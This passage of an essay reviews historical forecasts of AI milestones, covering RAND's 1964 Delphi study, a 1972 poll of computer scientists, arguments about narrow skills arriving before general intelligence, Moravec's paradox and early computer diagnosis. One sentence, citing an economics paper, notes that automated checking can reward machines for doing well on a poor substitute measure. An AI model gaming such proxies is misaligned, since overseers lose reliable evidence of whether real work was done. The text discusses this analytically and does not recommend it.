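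Gordon and Helmer found a pattern across the panels that gives an estimate of the quartiles for diagnosis and highways. When the median was x years away, the lower quartile averaged about two-thirds of x and the upper quartile about five-thirds of x. Counting from 1964, this gives roughly 1978 to 1999 for diagnosis and 1989 to 2027 for highways. These ranges are only rough guides, because the same rule gives 1981 to 2007 for the IQ machine, which is wider than the panel's actual range.

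The IQ item began as a much more ambitious question about when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of the panel's answers were "never". The science panel considered a nearly identical item and agreed that such a development was decades away, if it ever happened.

Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast became 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the final round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. This clarification moved the median to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000.

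The final item is therefore a long way from human-level AI. Fewer than one person in a thousand scores above 150, and those who do are usually good at many other kinds of intellectual work. A machine might get the same score and still be unable to do most jobs. Although the panel placed a test of general ability between two practical skills, it did not clearly place general intelligence there.

This item also explains the phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000. Muehlhauser gave the phrase as an example of a forecast too vague to score, but Gordon and Helmer had asked the panel a much more precise question.

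Most of the panel's reasons for its dates have to be guessed, but Gordon and Helmer did record why a minority expected automated diagnosis to take longer than the others did. The minority argued that some symptoms are hard to express as numbers. They added that bacteria and viruses keep adapting, so the medical judgements behind an automated system would need constant revision. The first objection concerns whether a machine can do the job at all, while the need for revision would remain even if a system matched doctors when it was tested.

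Helmer put two of the forecasts in a similar order in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967). He called it "very probable" that highly intelligent machines would be working with scientists and engineers by 2000, and thought fully automated highways were less probable but still had a good chance. This only weakly supports the panel's order, because Helmer had run the 1964 study and was probably drawing on its results. His confidence was also poorly calibrated, since he listed a permanent Moon colony by 2000 as virtually certain.

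### How accurate the three dates were

The panellists' instructions help in choosing a milestone. The second questionnaire told them to date gradual developments by when the effect on society would no longer be negligible. A single working program would not meet that standard. Unsupervised service might, if enough people used it, and widespread use certainly would. Other items on the list specify "widespread use", which suggests that the diagnosis and highway items required less.

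The IQ item is different because it requires only that a machine be available. A machine that scores above 150 even once has outscored nearly everyone, so demonstration and parity happen at the same time. Unsupervised service and widespread use do not apply to a test score.

Engineers had shown cars driving themselves on a California motorway by 1997, and a driverless taxi service opened to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

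| Item and median | Demonstration | Parity | Unsupervised service | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of medical symptoms, 1985 | 24 years too late | 13 years too late | 33 years too early | At least 41 years too early |
| Score above 150 on IQ tests, 1990 | At least 30 years too early | At least 30 years too early | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Automated highways and car autopilots, 2002 | At least 5 years too late | At least 18 years too early | 18 years too early | At least 24 years too early |

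The diagnosis forecast has the same errors as the invented one, which was also for 1985. The congenital heart disease program came three years before RAND published its study. Either the panellists did not know about it or, more likely, they meant something broader than diagnosing one group of diseases. Judged by the effect on society, their date was probably 33 to 41 years too early, or more.

The median IQ forecast was at least 30 years too early, because no machine could read a complete printed test, including its diagrams, before the 2020s. People can still dispute whether today's language models have fulfilled the forecast, since a model may have seen the questions during training, and its score would then be weak evidence of how well it reasons. If none of them has fulfilled it, the median was at least 36 years too early.

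Over the last two rounds on this item, the panel moved closer to agreement on the wrong answer. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes the years when language models became able to attempt the test. In the final round, the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000 and ended before those years. The panellists who gave unusually late dates were closer to the truth, but the final summary gave them less weight. The change may be due partly to the new definition of "comprehend", which made the task sound easier, and partly to new panellists.

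The highway item is the hardest to score because it combines two technologies: automated highways, where equipment in the road can do much of the guiding, and adaptive autopilots, which are in the car itself. The Phoenix taxis had autopilots but no automated highway, and they ran in a limited area. If the item requires both technologies, it is fair to say that the event has not happened, which makes the forecast at least 24 years too early. Even so, the highway date was more accurate than the diagnosis date at every milestone in the table where both were too early. It was also the later date, so the panellists had allowed more time for setbacks.

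The use of 50% dates cannot explain errors this large. Across the whole study, the date by which panellists were 90% confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. Applying that ratio gives a 90% date of about 2002 for diagnosis, 16 years before the FDA authorised a system that works without a doctor, and about 2011 for the IQ machine.

Whether the panel had the right order depends on what counts as reaching each milestone. If a demonstration is enough, the panel was wrong to put the IQ test before driving, because cars drove themselves before any machine could attempt a whole IQ test. If diagnosis and driving must both be in widespread use, it was wrong to put diagnosis first, since a language model may already have passed the IQ test and computers still make only a small share of diagnoses. The full order is right if driving must be in widespread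 use but diagnosis requires only a working system, even one that must be in service without supervision.

That mixed standard has some justification. A program can interpret symptoms for one patient at a time, whereas an automated highway needs many suitable cars to be much use. In their sketch of 2100, Gordon and Helmer wrote of "completely automated highway transportation", which also suggests that they were thinking of a whole system. The panel's placing of newspapers printed at home after automated highways is another sign that the dates reflect more than technical difficulty, since printing a page is the easier problem. The panel may have doubted that people would want such newspapers.

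RAND's own review of the study is more favorable. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation among the predictions that came true. It does not compare the dates, which matter for translation because Gordon and Helmer had expected translating machines to be helping worldwide communication by 1984. The experts did not always expect things too soon, however. Bauman points out that the population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

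### The poll of computer scientists in 1972

The RAND panels included few people who worked on intelligent machines. A 1972 poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to that field when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

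The poll seems to have had a single round, unlike a Delphi study. It offered only a few possible answers, and 63 people each chose one.

| Time until adult human level | Year | Number of answers | Minimum error at the end of 2026, if no machine qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | – |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 44 years too early |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 34 years too early |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 4 years too early |
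| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | Still open |

The middle answer is 50 years, so the median year was 2022. Only one respondent expected success within ten years.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to question the belief that early researchers were absurdly optimistic. She pointed out that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong, and that the median of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. She acknowledged that the answer options may have made respondents seem more cautious than they were, because someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50, though someone who expected 70 might also have rounded down.

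Her figure is out of date because the 50-year answers ran out in 2022. If no machine yet has the intelligence of an adult human, 37 of the 63 answers (59%) were too early and the other 26 are still open. The average error so far is about 11 years, counting the open answers as zero. The 17 people who chose 10 or 20 years have missed by more than 30 years, and the 20 who chose 50 years have missed by four.

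If a language model released between 2023 and 2026 does instead qualify as human-level AI, the 50-year answers were wrong by at most four years, which is better than any of the dated forecasts by Turing, Simon, Good and Minsky in the earlier table. The 26 people who said "more than 50 years" were then literally right, although some may have meant several centuries. On either view, the median answer in 1972 was a reasonable forecast, and it will become a poor one only if human-level AI is still a long way off.

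Grace also compared the poll with a collection of AI predictions, mostly public statements, assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. The collection had only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so the 63 people in the poll outnumber the other early forecasters in it by more than five to one. If the two groups disagree, it makes more sense to treat the famous forecasters as the unusual ones.

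Grace concluded that the collection included the 1972 poll twice by accident, the second time under the names of Firschein and Coles. The second entry came from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which reprinted what appear to be the same results. The paper also presented a Delphi study by its four authors, who worked at Lockheed's research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute. Counting the reprinted table as separate evidence would give the false impression that two groups of experts independently reached the same cautious view.

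The poll may understate how hopeful many first-generation researchers were in 1960, because by 1972 they had seen more than 15 years of slow progress since the Dartmouth conference. Some doubt seems to have been common already by 1964, when RAND's science panel thought machines might never become the leading intelligence on earth. But most of the panel's members were not AI researchers, and becoming the leading intelligence on earth would take much more than matching the intelligence of one adult.

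## Why a narrow capability would be expected before general intelligence

Simon expected a computer chess champion before machines that could do any work a person can, and the RAND panel expected automated diagnosis before a high machine score on an IQ test. The logical argument for this order is that human-level AI requires all the separate skills, so it cannot arrive before the last of them. The argument does not determine how long after a given narrow skill human-level AI will arrive, and the gap could be zero or centuries.

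### The last-task argument

Suppose that machines have to master a list of tasks before anyone will call them human-level AI. The argument that driving cannot come later has three premises:

- Human-level AI arrives only when machines can do every task on the list.
- Driving is on the list.
- Driving means the same thing in both forecasts, with the same standard and the same milestone.

If machines master the tasks in the years T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, then

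T(human-level AI) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) ≥ T(driving)

The two sides of the first inequality are equal if the definition of human-level AI lets different machines do different tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* used a definition like this, based on what machines could do "collectively". If a single machine has to do everything, engineers may need more time to combine the skills, which would delay human-level AI further. Driving and human-level AI can also arrive together, either because driving is the last task machines master or because the first machine able to drive can also do everything else.

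The same reasoning applies to probabilities. In any future where human-level AI exists by 2040, machines can also drive by 2040, and there may be other futures where they can drive but not do everything else. So for any year t,

P(driving by t) ≥ P(human-level AI by t)

A person who gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2040 but AI driving only a 40% chance has made a mistake, unless the two forecasts use different standards. Their median year for driving should also be no later than their median year for human-level AI. A panel can break this rule even when none of its members does, if different members answer the two questions.

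Grace and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two questions in their 2023 survey, both worded as they had been in 2016. One was about every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and the other about every occupation (full automation of labour, or FAOL). An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of simpler ones, so they argued that once HLMI arrives, FAOL should already be here or be close. Respondents nevertheless dated FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI.

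For the same reason, "human-level" is a misleading name. AI Impacts (2014) points out that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be much better than people at many of them. Computers passed people at arithmetic long ago, and they won't get worse at it while engineers work on the remaining skills. AI will therefore reach human level only when its weakest skill catches up.

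### How long the gap could be

A simple example shows how much the gap can vary. Suppose that each task has an exponential arrival time with a median of 20 years. This means that as long as machines have not mastered the task, their chance of doing so in the coming year stays the same. The probability that they master it within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/20)

If the arrival times of n tasks are independent, the probability that machines master all of them within t years is this expression raised to the power n. Setting that to one half gives the median for the whole list:

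t = −20 × log₂(1 − 2^(−1/n))

| Number of tasks | Median for all of them, if independent | Median for all of them, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 35 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 78 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 144 years | 20 years |

If driving is one of ten independent tasks, its median is 20 years and the median for completing the whole list is 78 years, 58 years later. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, the two medians are the same. In either case, driving never comes after the whole list.

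If the dates are independent, knowing when machines mastered one task would not help a forecaster predict when they will master the others. A long list will then probably include a few tasks that take far longer than 20 years, and general intelligence arrives only when machines master the last of them. With perfect correlation, machines master every task in this example in the same year, so a longer list does not delay general intelligence.

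The arrival times of different abilities are probably partly correlated, because faster chips and better learning methods help with many tasks at once. But a task that needs its own sensors, data or legal permission can be delayed when others are not.

Machines can become able to do different tasks at different times even if a single cause drives all the progress. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model progress as a single index that rises over time, and machines can do any task whose complexity is below the index. They prefer to measure complexity by how much computation a machine needs for the task. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform all the tasks that humans can.

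Suppose one task needs 1,000 times as much computation as another. If available computation doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, the harder task becomes possible about 20 years after the easier one. If it doubles every six months, which Korinek and Suh give as the recent pace for the computing power used in leading AI systems, the gap is about five years. A forecaster who knew how much computation each task needs would be sure of the order, but would also need the rate of progress to estimate the gap.

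This model also suggests what the independence assumption might represent. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, so that the number remaining halves every 20 years, a task picked at random has exactly the exponential arrival time used in the example. The median time until machines can do all of ten randomly picked tasks is then 78 years, even though one process drives them all. Here, independence comes from not knowing which tasks are hard. Not knowing how fast the index will rise makes the dates correlated, because a faster or slower rise would move them all in the same direction.

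In that scenario, machines never master every task, because there is no upper limit on how complex a task can be. Korinek and Suh also consider a limited range of tasks, on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing power. In one version of this, machines master every task in 20 years, and in another they take five. In a further scenario, machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks, perhaps most desk work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Machines master the easier tasks first in all these scenarios, but the time they take to master every task ranges from five years to infinity.

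Survey forecasts also put narrow abilities before human-level AI, but the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the full results of the 2016 survey. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming truck drivers by 2027, surgeons by 2053 and people at every task by 2061. This put truck driving 34 years ahead of human-level AI and surgery eight years ahead. When the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for human-level AI moved to 2138, and the gaps grew to 111 and 85 years.

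### When the order can reverse

General intelligence could come before a narrow skill if its definition leaves that skill out. A machine could score above 150 on an IQ test, as in RAND's final question, or do all desk work, without being able to drive. In their summary, Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability to do all human tasks, but in their introduction they define it as the ability to do all cognitive tasks. The first definition clearly includes driving, but it is debatable whether the second does, because a driver also has to control a vehicle.

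Diagnosis fits more easily into desk work, at least when someone else has examined the patient. If general intelligence is defined by desk work, it could therefore include diagnosis from written notes, which would then come no later than general intelligence. A diagnosis that requires the machine to feel a patient's abdomen could still come later.

Some definitions of general intelligence require most tasks instead of all of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Driving could be among the remaining tasks. If nine of the ten independent tasks in the earlier example are enough, the median time to general intelligence falls from 78 years to about 52. Any particular task then has a one-in-ten chance of being mastered only after general intelligence arrives.

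Another definition compares the machine with a typical person. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes human-level AI from general AI by pointing out that many people cannot multiply 13 by 17 or remember the name of someone they have just met. A machine could match an ordinary person and share these limitations. In countries where most adults drive, human-level AI in this sense would have to be able to drive, but it would not have to diagnose disease, which most adults cannot do.

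The order can also reverse if the narrow forecast has extra requirements, such as a body. A general machine running in a data centre cannot drive until someone connects it to a car with suitable sensors and controls. This delay might be short, since a machine able to do all the work of engineers could help design the equipment, but driving would still come second.

A forecast may also include a price requirement. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* distinguishes a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human worker, and suggests that the first could plausibly come years earlier. If a machine costs ten times as much as a human driver and its cost halves every two years, it will match the driver's price after nearly seven years. Someone who forecasts human-level AI at any price, but driving only when it is as cheap as a taxi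 driver, could therefore date driving nearly seven years later without contradiction.

Surveys sometimes set an easier standard for single tasks than for general intelligence. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. They required machines to be cheaper than human workers for HLMI, but not for single tasks. This difference strengthens the case for expecting single tasks first. Comparing an HLMI date with a car company's date for selling driverless cars would be a mistake, however, because the company's date also depends on price, law and demand.

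A machine can become technically able to do a job long before it is licensed to do it. In diagnosis, 46 years passed between a program that matched doctors on one kind of illness and a program that worked unsupervised on another. A general machine might pass every test of medical skill years before a regulator lets it treat patients alone. Some jobs may never pass to machines. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies might choose to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even after machines could do their work.

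Widespread use may also be impossible if computing power is scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for this. Suppose that in the long run people supply L hours of labour to a physical job that is essential for economic growth, and that replacing an hour takes α units of computing power. If the total computing power available can never exceed Q, and

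αL > Q

then people always keep some of that job. Driving is an unlikely example, since a computer that fits in a car can do it. But the result shows how machines could be able to do every task while one essential narrow skill still failed to reach widespread use.

All these reversals are consistent with the last-task argument, because in each one the forecaster either left the narrow skill off the list or held it to a different standard.

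### Whether driving everywhere requires general intelligence

A task is AI-complete if only a machine with human-level general intelligence could do it fully. If driving is AI-complete, a machine that can drive is already human-level AI, so human-level AI cannot come later than driving. Driving cannot come later than human-level AI either, according to the last-task argument, so the two must arrive together.

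Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-complete problems. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has an equivalent proof for AI-complete tasks, because most of the tasks usually given that label, such as understanding language, have no exact mathematical definition.

The label has also been a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for machines. Researchers once applied it to computer vision and machine translation. Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay critical of simple rules for predicting AI, notes that object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, when no machine had anything like general intelligence. Language models now translate well, although people still dispute whether any of them is human-level.

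A defender of the label can reply that these machines do only a restricted version of the task. Naming the objects in a photograph is easier than understanding what is happening in it, and translating a news report is easier than translating a poem. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any task that machines master can afterwards be called the restricted version.

Driving everywhere is a plausible AI-complete task because almost anything can happen on a road. A driver may have to interpret a police officer's improvised gestures, judge whether a flooded road is passable or decide what to do when a passenger collapses. Each situation is rare for any one driver, but designers of self-driving cars cannot simply ignore them. If one occurred every 100,000 miles, a person driving 10,000 miles a year would meet one about once a decade, while a fleet of 10,000 cars each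 driving that distance would meet about 1,000 a year.

There are also good reasons to doubt that driving requires general intelligence. When its software cannot interpret a situation, a car can often stop safely, and it can signal a person for help. Human drivers also make mistakes in unusual situations. If the standard is to crash no more often than the average driver, a car can make up for some failures in those situations by performing better in ordinary traffic.

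Whether driving is AI-complete therefore depends on the standard. Matching the average driver's crash rate probably isn't AI-complete, but handling every situation a good driver could, on any road and without stopping for help, may be close to it. Driving in a limited operating domain (the places, roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for) is clearly not AI-complete, because driverless taxis were serving the public around Phoenix in 2020, years before the earliest language models that might count as human-level AI.

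### Practical reasons for expecting narrow systems first

If a general machine can drive and diagnose disease, those abilities must arrive no later than the machine does. Forecasters expected them to arrive much earlier, which doesn't follow from logic alone, so they needed practical reasons for expecting it.

One reason is that engineers can restrict a narrow system to a few diseases or a few roads, whereas general intelligence is by definition unrestricted. Researchers deliberately adopted such restrictions after the disappointments of the 1960s. Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson, who wrote that AI research shifted during the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because building general systems was "very hard".

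Engineers can also give a narrow machine special sensors. An electrocardiogram records electrical activity in the heart that a doctor cannot see or feel, and a car can measure distances with radar. With the right measurements, a machine can skip part of the work that people do with their eyes and general knowledge.

Narrow tasks often have a measurable goal as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that work people can measure well will be automated earlier, because the measurements provide data for training and checking a machine. It warns that when no reliable measure of quality exists, automated checking rewards machines for doing well on a poor substitute. A task that now needs flexible expertise may become automatable once someone finds a good way to measure the results.

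Normal Tech contrasts chess with law. A chess program can play millions of games and get an immediate result from each, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each. Diagnosis is closer to chess when surgery or a later test reveals what was wrong. Driving is hard to measure because crashes, though easy to count, are too rare to give much feedback on each decision.

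Prototypes also make forecasting easier. The congenital heart disease program already existed when the RAND panel gave its dates, so anyone who knew about it could ask how long it would take to improve it and extend it to more diseases. Forecasters had no rough version of general intelligence to extrapolate from.

A narrow system can also attract paying customers before it is much use for anything else. R1, an expert system, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 the company had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with another 500 in development. Savings like these can pay for further work, while a half-finished general machine may not be worth buying.

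These advantages make an early demonstration likely, but they are weaker evidence that a system can work unsupervised. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes expert systems as brittle, meaning they often failed in situations their makers had not foreseen. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense without noticing, so they left it out of the rules. This weakness stays hidden in a restricted setting and appears when someone uses the system outside it.

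### Moravec's paradox

Many early forecasters judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for people. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easier for machines than tasks people find easy. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

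Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication much harder. Computers could multiply such numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

Before they knew this, researchers had little reason to treat seeing as a major obstacle. Mitchell quotes Simon's view that everything interesting in thought takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. She also quotes Shannon, who in 1961 confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. This forecast was much bolder than his remarks about translation and pattern recognition in the same period, and it was at least 50 years too early if he meant a machine that could move and act as capably as a fictional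 robot.

The paradox helps explain why computers matched doctors on some illnesses decades before cars could drive alone in traffic. The diagnostic programs of the 1960s and 1970s only had to reason from a list of findings, because people had already examined the patient. A driverless car has to turn raw images and other signals into a description of the road, predict what will move and control the vehicle, all within a fraction of a second. The RAND panel deserves some credit for expecting driverless cars later than computer diagnosis. A forecaster in 1964 could easily have thought driving was the simpler problem, since almost anyone can learn to do it and diagnosis requires extensive training.

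Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Erdil thinks age is only part of the explanation. A skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, or natural selection would have done little to improve it. His example is basic communication, which is old, but which computers do with each other far faster than people can.

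Evolution cannot have encoded these skills directly in the genes. Erdil estimates that the connections in a human brain could hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the genome holds around 400 megabytes. He concludes that evolution improved the brain's design and how it learns, and that each person learns to see and move from experience. If so, engineers need to find equally good learning methods, or make up for worse ones with more data and computing power.

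Erdil also suggests why people misjudge how hard tasks are. We tend to call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than everyone else. A great mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one, but most people walk about equally well, so walking looks easy. As a rough rule, the bigger the gap between the best people and the median person with equal training, the earlier machines should take over the task. Erdil therefore expected mathematics, research and software engineering to be automated before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

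AI researchers' forecasts do not always follow Erdil's rule. The rule suggests that machines will be able to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal before they can install the wiring in a new house. In the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was 22 years for the theorems and 17 years for the wiring.

Normal Tech argues that Moravec's paradox has no predictive value. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out makes the tasks that are hard for people seem easy for machines, and the easy ones seem hard.

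This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law. Even Moravec's example of intelligence tests has held up poorly, because cars drove themselves on a motorway before any machine could read and answer a whole printed IQ test. The effort a task takes people is still an unreliable guide to how difficult it will be for machines, and this weaker claim is enough to explain why many early researchers underestimated the difficulty of perception.

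Normal Tech instead distinguishes closed domains, which have fixed rules, from open ones, where anything may be relevant. This distinction explains some cases that the paradox does not. Reasoning about chess moves was much easier for computers than reasoning about law, although both are abstract and difficult for people. The distinction also fits diagnosis, where programs did well on one group of illnesses long before anyone could trust them to diagnose whatever illness a patient had.

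Neither rule gives a date. The main ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision already existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers lacked the hardware to make them work. Someone who knew in 1988 that vision was hard could not have inferred from that that the breakthrough would take another 24 years.

### The first-step fallacy and the opposite route

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating each new narrow skill as a sign that general intelligence is near. Mitchell repeats a comparison by Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

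The ten-task example shows when the inference fails. At the start, the median wait for machines to master all ten tasks is 78 years. Suppose they master one immediately. If the tasks are independent, the median wait for the other nine is still 75 years, only three years shorter. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, machines master the other nine at the same moment as the first. It is a fallacy to assume a strong correlation without evidence.

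Early researchers had a reason to assume a path from narrow abilities to general intelligence, because they believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue's victory counted against that belief, but people still described later systems as first steps. Mitchell's examples are Watson, which IBM called a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which was described as a step toward general intelligence. She follows Dreyfus in identifying common sense as the unexpected obstacle on the supposed path.

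GPT-3 is a harder case than Deep Blue because its developers trained it to predict text, and it could then attempt many tasks from a few examples in the user's instructions. Success at one of those tasks is better evidence of ability at the others than a chess victory was for Deep Blue, because the same training produced all of those abilities. It is still weak evidence about tasks that the training did not cover, such as controlling a car.

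Most early forecasters expected engineers to build a separate machine for each skill and perhaps combine the machines later. With a general-purpose model, developers instead improve one system, and it gains narrow skills, including some skill at diagnosis, without anyone having to program them separately.

The last-task argument still holds if diagnosis comes from a general-purpose model. A model that can diagnose disease but cannot do most other jobs is not human-level AI, so diagnosis has come first. If the model becomes able to diagnose on the same day that it becomes able to do everything else, the two arrive together. Only a forecast that requires a separate diagnostic machine could come true after human-level AI, because people may not bother to build that machine once the general model works.

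But the gap may be much shorter. When a single improvement gives a model many skills, their arrival times become more correlated, and the wait for the whole list falls from 78 years towards 20. The effect is probably strongest for desk work, where text supplies much of the training data. Erdil finds it unsurprising that engineers built chatbots fluent in English before they built autonomous robots, because language evolved much more recently than movement. A model trained heavily on text could catch up with people at most written work while still lagging at physical tasks. If general intelligence is defined by desk work alone, it could then arrive before a car that can drive everywhere.

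## Computer diagnosis from 1959 to the 1990s

By the end of the 1970s, programs had matched or beaten specialists in tests of diagnosing acute abdominal pain and choosing drugs for meningitis. But doctors still hardly ever consulted a computer about a difficult case in 1987, two years after the date RAND had forecast for automated interpretation of symptoms. The programs did well when the list of possible diseases was short, but were less reliable on a wider range of diseases or in other hospitals.

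### Diagnosis as a probability problem

*Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) described a doctor's reasoning in terms of symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Logic can rule out diseases that conflict with the findings, probability can rank the ones that remain, and value theory can weigh the risks and benefits of treating them. According to History of Information's *Robert Ledley Begins Expert Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, the article also taught doctors to build a diagnostic database on cards, which they could start without a computer.

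The probability step uses Bayes' theorem, which combines how common a disease is with how often it produces a particular finding. Suppose that of 100 patients with acute abdominal pain, 30 have appendicitis and 70 have pain that will go away by itself. Suppose also that the pain has moved to the lower right side in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. That makes 24 patients with appendicitis and 14 without, so the probability of appendicitis for a patient with this finding is

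24 / (24 + 14) = 63%

Loss of appetite affects 90% of the first group and 45% of the second. Multiplying again to include this finding gives 21.6 patients with appendicitis and 6.3 without, which raises the probability of appendicitis to 77%. A Bayesian program repeats this calculation for every disease on its list and every finding, and reports the most probable disease.

The second multiplication assumes that the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If every patient whose pain had moved had also lost their appetite, the second finding would add no information, and the right answer would still be 63%. The program also needs a large table of percentages. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, tried two ways of filling it, by counting findings in 600 earlier patients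 and by asking six clinicians to estimate the percentages.

Another group wanted computers to work out the disease categories themselves. *Digital Futures Past* (2019) describes a 1959 IBM symposium talk by B.J. Davis, a blood specialist on a Cornell team. Davis claimed that a computer could diagnose disease from "raw data" instead of textbooks. His team had used an IBM 704 to sort symptoms and signs into clusters, which largely matched the textbook diagnoses. The match was encouraging, but it also meant that the analysis had found little that doctors didn't already know.

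Ledley and Lusted were more cautious about practice than about theory. In *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (1959), they wrote that the subject had attracted wide interest but few published studies, and that the methods still needed much testing under practical conditions.

### Schwartz's forecast for 2000

William Schwartz, a professor of medicine at Tufts University in Boston, made a bolder forecast in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970), he expected computers to have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". The abstract gives no year for this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), he and two MIT researchers restated the forecast with a date, saying that by 2000 computers would have "an entirely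 new role in medicine" as a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect.

The part of the forecast about replacing doctors' thinking most closely matches computer diagnosis without a doctor's supervision, which arrived for one eye disease in 2018. If the date of 2000 applies to that part too, it was 18 years too early.

Schwartz's prediction that computers would extend the doctor's intellect by 2000 is harder to score. The program for acute abdominal pain was improving doctors' diagnoses by the mid-1980s, and if that counts, his date was about 15 years too late. But the program helped with only one kind of pain, and Schwartz had predicted an entirely new role for computers in medicine. He seems to have meant something in widespread use, and in 2000 doctors still made most diagnoses without a computer's advice. If the language models that doctors now consult fill the role he had in mind,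 his date was more than 20 years too early.

He was more accurate about the obstacles. He warned that the change would bring psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, and several of these appear in later explanations of why doctors used the programs so little.

### The Leeds trial

In the 1972 trial in Leeds, the computer diagnosed 91.8% of cases correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinicians. The program used the findings that a registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, recorded on first seeing each patient. The registrars' own diagnoses were right in 77% of cases. The timing favoured the senior clinicians, who often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

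The difference mattered most in deciding whether to operate. The program correctly classified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. If the surgeons had always followed it, they would have performed six unnecessary operations and would not have delayed surgery for any patient with appendicitis. They actually performed more than twenty unnecessary operations and kept six patients with appendicitis waiting for over eight hours.

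The researchers had picked a favourable problem, however. Only seven categories covered 97% of the patients, and surgeons could usually confirm the diagnosis by operating. The largest category, with 49% of patients, was "non-specific abdominal pain", which meant that nobody found a cause needing surgery. The program could not name a condition outside its list, so it was bound to misdiagnose eight patients with rarer emergencies, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The team denied having created "computer diagnosis" and compared the program to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor but does not make the diagnosis.

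### MYCIN's rules and its blinded test

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, instead reached its answers from knowledge stored as hundreds of separate if-then rules. One rule says that if the patient has an organism that needs treating, then the program should choose a treatment.

The program works backwards from that goal. It searches for rules whose "then" part would settle whether there is such an organism, and the "if" parts of those rules become new questions. When the rules cannot supply an answer, the program prompts the doctor for one.

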